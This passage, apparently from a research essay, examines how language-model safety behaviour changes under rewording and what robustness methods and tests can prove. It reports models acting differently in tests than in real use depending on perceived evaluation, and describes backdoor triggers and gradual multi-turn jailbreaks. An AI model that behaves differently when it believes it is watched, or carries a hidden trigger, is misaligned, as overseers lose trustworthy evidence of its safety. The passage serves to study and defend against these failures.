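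The trade-off appears in every row, but its size varies greatly. The correction causes little loss on plain prompts for Qwen under format changes, but for Llama under text changes it is worthwhile only if altered prompts are common. The results also varied widely between tasks, especially for Llama under format changes. The trade-off may be avoidable, since adding an extra penalty on corrections to plain prompts let some settings avoid any loss on those prompts in at least one task.

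For ordinary distances, if a score has Lipschitz constant γ, an input change of size r can't move it by more than γr, so the average shift can't exceed γr either. Zhou and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they also argue that a small Lipschitz constant can't ensure steadiness when the average shift is large. Their argument does hold for variance, because shifts can have low variance and a large average. If a new layout lowers every score by exactly 1.5, the shifts have no variance, yet many answers may change.

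### Limiting how steeply a network can respond

A Lipschitz limit is the most literal way to regularize the prompt map, but standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues therefore changed both the network and its training. They removed the normalization steps and scaled down the attention scores. They also replaced the plain sum of each layer's input and the result of its calculation with a weighted average, giving weight (N − 1)/N to the input and 1/N to the result in a network with N layers. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. Combining these limits gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

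On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2 percent of next tokens correctly. A comparable model without the limits reached 39.4 percent. Matching that accuracy required four times as much training text and relaxing the limits until the bound was 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

On easier tasks, tighter bounds barely reduced performance. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted the text better than a published baseline, though the researchers note that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Two image classifiers with bounds of 15 and 7,619 both reached about 45 percent accuracy, and the one with the smaller bound was harder to fool with adversarial examples.

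These results show a trade-off between accuracy and the provable bound on steepness, which may be far above the real steepness. On a large sample of text, the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ had no internal value above 160, while the ordinary model's values reached 148,480. The model with the bound may therefore have been quite steady in practice, but the experiment didn't measure how its output changed when the text changed.

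Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report only benefits from a related method. Their optimizer penalizes large weights, limits how much each matrix can stretch a vector and pulls the weights toward their starting values. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on artificially altered English, for example with the words shuffled or reversed. Perplexity was 4 to 7 percent lower than with ordinary training on the six altered languages compared. But the comparison includes no model trained on unaltered English with the new optimizer and no measured Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't show whether the model became less steep or whether the method made anything worse.

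### Averaging over altered inputs

Randomized smoothing leaves the model unchanged. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer.

When the inputs are numerical and the noise is Gaussian, averaging the model's score over the noise acts as a filter. It multiplies a ripple of wavelength w in the score by exp(−2π²σ²/w²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ = 0.5, a ripple of wavelength 10 keeps 95 percent of its size and one of wavelength 1 keeps less than 1 percent. Tikhonov's filter factor likewise keeps the strong components of a solution and removes the weak ones.

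Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer under the noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

which is the certified radius. With two possible answers, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ = 0.5 and 90 percent of the noisy copies lead to a refusal, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

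This matches the distance that Ford and colleagues calculated for a flat boundary, which is the worst case for the guarantee.

The guarantee takes many runs. Even if 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, we can be 95 percent confident only that p₁ is at least 0.97, which gives a radius of 0.94. The smoothed answer still jumps where the two options are equally common, and the radius shrinks to zero near that point.

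For text, the noise might delete or replace words, and the guarantee covers only changes of that kind. Suppose each copy keeps a random 30 percent of the words. "Without" in "take it without food" appears in 30 percent of the copies, so replacing it with "with" can change at most 30 percent of the votes. This makes the vote very steady, but the result will often stay the same when a changed word reverses the advice.

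Smoothing can help a model that often errs on altered inputs, as long as most altered copies of each prompt lead to the right answer. If 60 percent of the copies of every prompt do, a majority vote over enough copies is almost always correct. Zhou and colleagues warn that smoothing can't help a model that performs poorly on altered inputs, which is true if most copies of a prompt lead to the wrong answer.

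### Certificates for whole conversations

A safety guarantee for each reply gives a weaker guarantee for a whole conversation. If a model replies safely with probability at least p at every turn, whatever came before, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, that lower bound is about 60 percent after 10 turns and 36 percent after 20.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, derive better bounds from stronger assumptions:

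- Each of the attacker's messages is within a few character edits of a reference message. The main experiments allow five.
- Safe conversations fall into clusters, and for each cluster we know the worst-case probability of remaining safe within it or while moving to another.
- At every turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps at least a fixed share of its distance from unsafe states.

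The last assumption alone gives a bound of βᵏ. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the researchers estimated β at 0.79, so the bound is 31 percent for five turns and about 10 percent for ten. Their full method gave 36 and 13 percent, respectively. In tests with small character edits, the model stayed safe in 66 percent of trials for five turns and 49 percent for ten. For GPT-4o, the five-turn bound was 55 percent.

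These figures are estimates rather than guarantees, because the theorem requires β to hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker, and the researchers estimated it by sampling. They also built the clusters from 500 safe conversations, which may not resemble an attack. The reported bounds are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. The full method's formula is the cluster formula multiplied by a power of β, so it can never give a higher bound, yet the five-turn bounds are 0.36 for the full method and 0.34 for the clusters alone.

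Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that moves gradually from harmless requests to harmful ones. The models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, but such messages can be far more than five edits from the reference, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Why steadiness under one distance may not carry over

Limiting how much a model's behavior can change under one measure of distance helps under another only if inputs that are close by the second measure are also close by the first. If a remedy ensures that the probability of refusal changes by at most 0.01 per character edit, the refusal rates for two paraphrases 30 edits apart can still differ by 30 percentage points. The same limit causes excessive invariance when a few edits reverse the meaning, because the probability of refusal can barely change.

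The Lipschitz bounds of Newhouse and colleagues have this problem too. They measure a change by the token whose numbers move most, so rewriting a whole prompt can count as no larger than replacing one word. Each token's embedding has a typical entry of at most 1, so replacing a token can move the input by up to 2. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the logits can then move by up to 20 in the same measure, far more than it takes to turn a refusal into an answer.

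Consistency training can carry over poorly when a suggestion moves to a new position, even if its wording stays the same. Gupta and colleagues trained their models with the suggestion before the question and then moved it. Among suggestions that had about equal influence before training, matching activations in Llama-3.1-8B removed 82 percent of the harmful influence of those placed before the answer options, but only 17 percent for those placed after. Rate matching in the same model depended much less on position. The training also left the underlying mechanism in use. Resetting a few attention units to the values they had without the suggestion corrected between 60 and 91 percent of the remaining errors.

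The choice of distance matters as well, because a model can become steadier by one measure and less steady by another. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, its answers became steadier but the distance between its activations grew. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a case where the result reversed depending on whether training matched outputs or internal calculations. Gemma 3 27B tends to write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Training it to match its calm outputs nearly eliminated the distress, but all three methods that matched its internal calculations made the distress more common than in the untrained model.

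## What tests can show when behavior may jump

Developers can test a model on thousands of prompts before release, but users will send it billions that nobody tested. If developers assume that behavior changes slowly from one prompt to the next, they can apply each result to similar prompts, but jumps undermine that assumption. They can also draw the test prompts at random from the ones users send. This works with or without jumps, but it only puts a bound on the overall failure rate and can't show that any particular untested prompt is safe.

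### Covering the space of inputs

Suppose a response is safe whenever its score is at least 0, and the score has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the input. If a tested input has a positive score m, every input within distance m/L is also safe. For example, if L = 4 and m = 0.2, every input within 0.05 is safe. If there are enough tests for these safe regions to cover the whole input space, they prove that the system is safe everywhere.

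The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, each test in the example covers a box 0.1 wide. Ten tests cover a line and 100 cover a square, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes ten billion. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which applies this reasoning to automatic controllers, gives an upper bound of (2D/ε)^d tests for a space of diameter D in d dimensions, when each test covers a radius of ε.

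Random tests are less efficient, because many land in boxes that earlier tests have covered. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that M random tests miss at least one box. The bound is the sum of (1 − qᵢ)^M over all boxes, where qᵢ is the probability of hitting box i. For ten billion equally likely boxes, about 260 billion tests lower this bound to 5 percent. The embedding of a single token in a small chatbot has about 4,000 dimensions. Ordinary prompts probably vary in far fewer dimensions, but the number is unknown.

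The argument also requires a value for L. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that finding a network's smallest valid Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An overestimate is safe but shrinks the region around each test, and a bound as large as the 10²⁶⁴ that Newhouse and colleagues obtained for a transformer shrinks it to almost nothing.

A decision that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* proves a coverage guarantee for programs that predict how a simulated environment behaves, but because of this, the guarantee does not cover a wall in that environment. With a chatbot that either refuses or answers, testers would have to read the underlying score, since the reply shows only which side of the threshold a prompt is on.

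### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers draw n prompts independently from those that users send, run each one once and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 tests without a failure, this limit is 0.1 percent. The limit holds however sharply the model's behavior changes between similar prompts, because the calculation doesn't use the distance between prompts.

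A failure rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Reducing the limit to one expected failure in a million uses takes about three million tests with no failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures if more than a billion people run agents continuously.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. The predicted rates of undesired behaviors typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger.

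OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of one million conversations. Users may also ask for different things once a more capable model is available, so old conversations can differ from the ones the new model will have.

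Artificial tests can differ from real use in less obvious ways. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing what the test was measuring shifted the agent's success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. A failure rate from such a test may therefore depend on what the model takes the test to be about.

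### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a prompt safely once may still have a small chance of answering it unsafely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

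Drawing so many replies is expensive, so they turned to importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, and drew k replies x₁, …, xₖ from it. The estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful reply is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and p and q are the probabilities of the reply under the original and unsafe versions. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

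Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful reply 0.02 percent of the time to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 45 percent of the time to the rewording "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" A tester who ran the original wording a hundred times would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no harmful reply.

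On the logistic curve used earlier, this is a shift of about 8 in the score, compared with 2.5 for the sentence about acceptance in Vaid's experiment. A large margin is therefore not always enough protection, which weakens the assumption that valid rewordings shift the score only modestly. But this was the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so typical shifts are smaller. Some of the other estimates, such as one of five in a trillion, are far too low to check against 10,000 ordinary samples.

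In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt leads to a certain bad behavior, and find that −ln p for the worst prompts tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose −ln p is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase then halves −ln p, so the forecast is 4 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000. The worst prompt in 1,000 produces the bad behavior in about one of every 3,000 replies, while the worst in 100,000 would produce it in about one of every seven.

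When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method fits a trend to the ten worst test prompts and assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution. It can't predict a jump that is far from every tested prompt and doesn't affect that trend.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that automated searches for attacks find severe failures by favoring prompts that cause them, so they don't measure how probable such failures are in a given population of prompts.

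### Rewordings are not independent tests

The 3/n rule assumes independent tests. Suppose testers write 30 wordings of each of 100 scenarios, and the model passes all 3,000 tests. If it tends to treat different wordings of a scenario alike, this is weaker evidence than passing tests on 3,000 different scenarios. The loss is given by the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, states as

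1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the number of results per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, and the 3,000 tests are worth about 190 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate is then roughly 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

When every test passes, the results contain no information about ρ, so testers have to estimate it from other data. Similarly, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses outside data to estimate the variation between sources when a benchmark's problems come from only a few of them.

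Repeating the same prompt also has limited value. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated results on the same problem in a programming benchmark. Even at 0.59, any number of runs on one problem is worth at most about 1.7 independent problems (1/0.59). Repeated runs reduce the error from random variation in the replies, but not the error from testing too few problems.

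### What a single wording hides

Using one wording per scenario avoids counting similar tests as independent, but it makes the effect of wording impossible to measure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of test results into variance between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. Wording adds a third component. For S scenarios with W wordings each and R runs of each wording, the squared standard error of the average failure rate is

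a/S + b/(SW) + c/(SWR),

where a is the variance between scenarios, b the variance between wordings of the same scenario and c the variance between runs of the same wording. This assumes that testers draw the scenarios and wordings at random.

Suppose the average failure rate is 10 percent, with a = 0.04, b = 0.03 and c = 0.02. The table shows four ways to use 1,200 runs.

| Scenarios | Wordings per scenario | Runs per wording | Standard error (percentage points) | Can testers isolate the effect of wording? |
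|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 20 | 3.4 | No |
| 60 | 5 | 4 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 300 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | No |

The last design gives the most precise average, but it can't distinguish a model that always fails in a tenth of the scenarios from one that fails on a tenth of the wordings in every scenario. The average may also be wrong if researchers write all the prompts themselves, since their wording may differ from users' wording.

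### How to report the variation

Testers can separate the effect of wording from chance by comparing pairs of replies. In the example, two replies to the same wording disagree 4 percent of the time (twice c), while replies to two different wordings of the same scenario disagree 10 percent of the time (twice the sum of b and c). Because both figures compare one reply with one other, the difference of 6 percentage points is the effect of wording. The experiment on everyday quarrels lacked such a matched baseline.

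A useful report would give both figures and the flip rate for each prompt, because an average can hide a few very unstable prompts. People should check beforehand that the rewordings don't change which behavior is right. As with the beekeepers, the test also needs pairs of similar prompts that call for different behavior.

The margin of error should reflect the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variance. According to ExecutiveGov, it also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The same distinction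 applies between a fixed set of wordings and all the wordings people might use.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports average effects separately from the consistency of individual results. It tests an added instruction meant to stop medical chatbots from answering with unsafe confidence. On a set of 80 cases, the original instruction reduced such answers by 29.4 percentage points, and two paraphrases reduced them by 29.4 and 28.1 points. In a separate check with five random runs, individual results agreed across all five runs only 68 percent of the time, but the average benefit remained large in every run. The evidence for the average effect is much stronger than the evidence about any single reply.

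The wording of the judge's instructions needs testing too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. The judge labeled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the version. Changes in surface wording alone shifted the result by up to 20 percentage points.

### Wording in developers' safety cases

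In a safety case, developers present evidence and reasoning that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. The nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that those for AI alignment differ significantly from established practice in industries like these.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Neither document has a separate heading for variation in wording. OpenAI's simulated deployments replay conversations in users' own words, but this can't show whether a paraphrase would have changed the reply.

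Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardized safety claims that others can clearly verify or falsify. A claim about how a model responds to different wordings of the same scenario could meet that standard. For example, a developer might state that in 490 of 500 published scenarios, the model responded safely to all ten wordings in each of five runs. An auditor with access to the model could repeat the test, and could add new wordings to check whether the developer had trained the model on the published ones.

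### Steady behavior can still be unsafe

Well-posedness makes test results more informative, but a well-posed behavior can still be harmful. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of ibuprofen however the user words the question has a flip rate of zero. This fault is easier to find because any wording will reveal it. If only one wording in 100 led to the dangerous dose, a test of ten randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

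Someone can also train a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular cue, such as a code word. This is called a backdoor, and measuring average stability won't reveal the jump it causes. If the code word appears in one prompt in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Paraphrases of ordinary prompts won't contain it either, so the flip rate will look normal. The 3/n limit remains correct for past use, but it doesn't apply when a person who knows the code word puts it in every prompt.

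The covering argument accounts for the backdoor, because a valid Lipschitz constant has to be large enough to include the change that the code word causes. But a steeper change means a larger constant and a smaller safe region around each test, so even more tests are needed, and there were already too many to run. To find a backdoor, developers have to look for it specifically, for example by searching for unusual triggers, inspecting the training data or studying the model's internal calculations.
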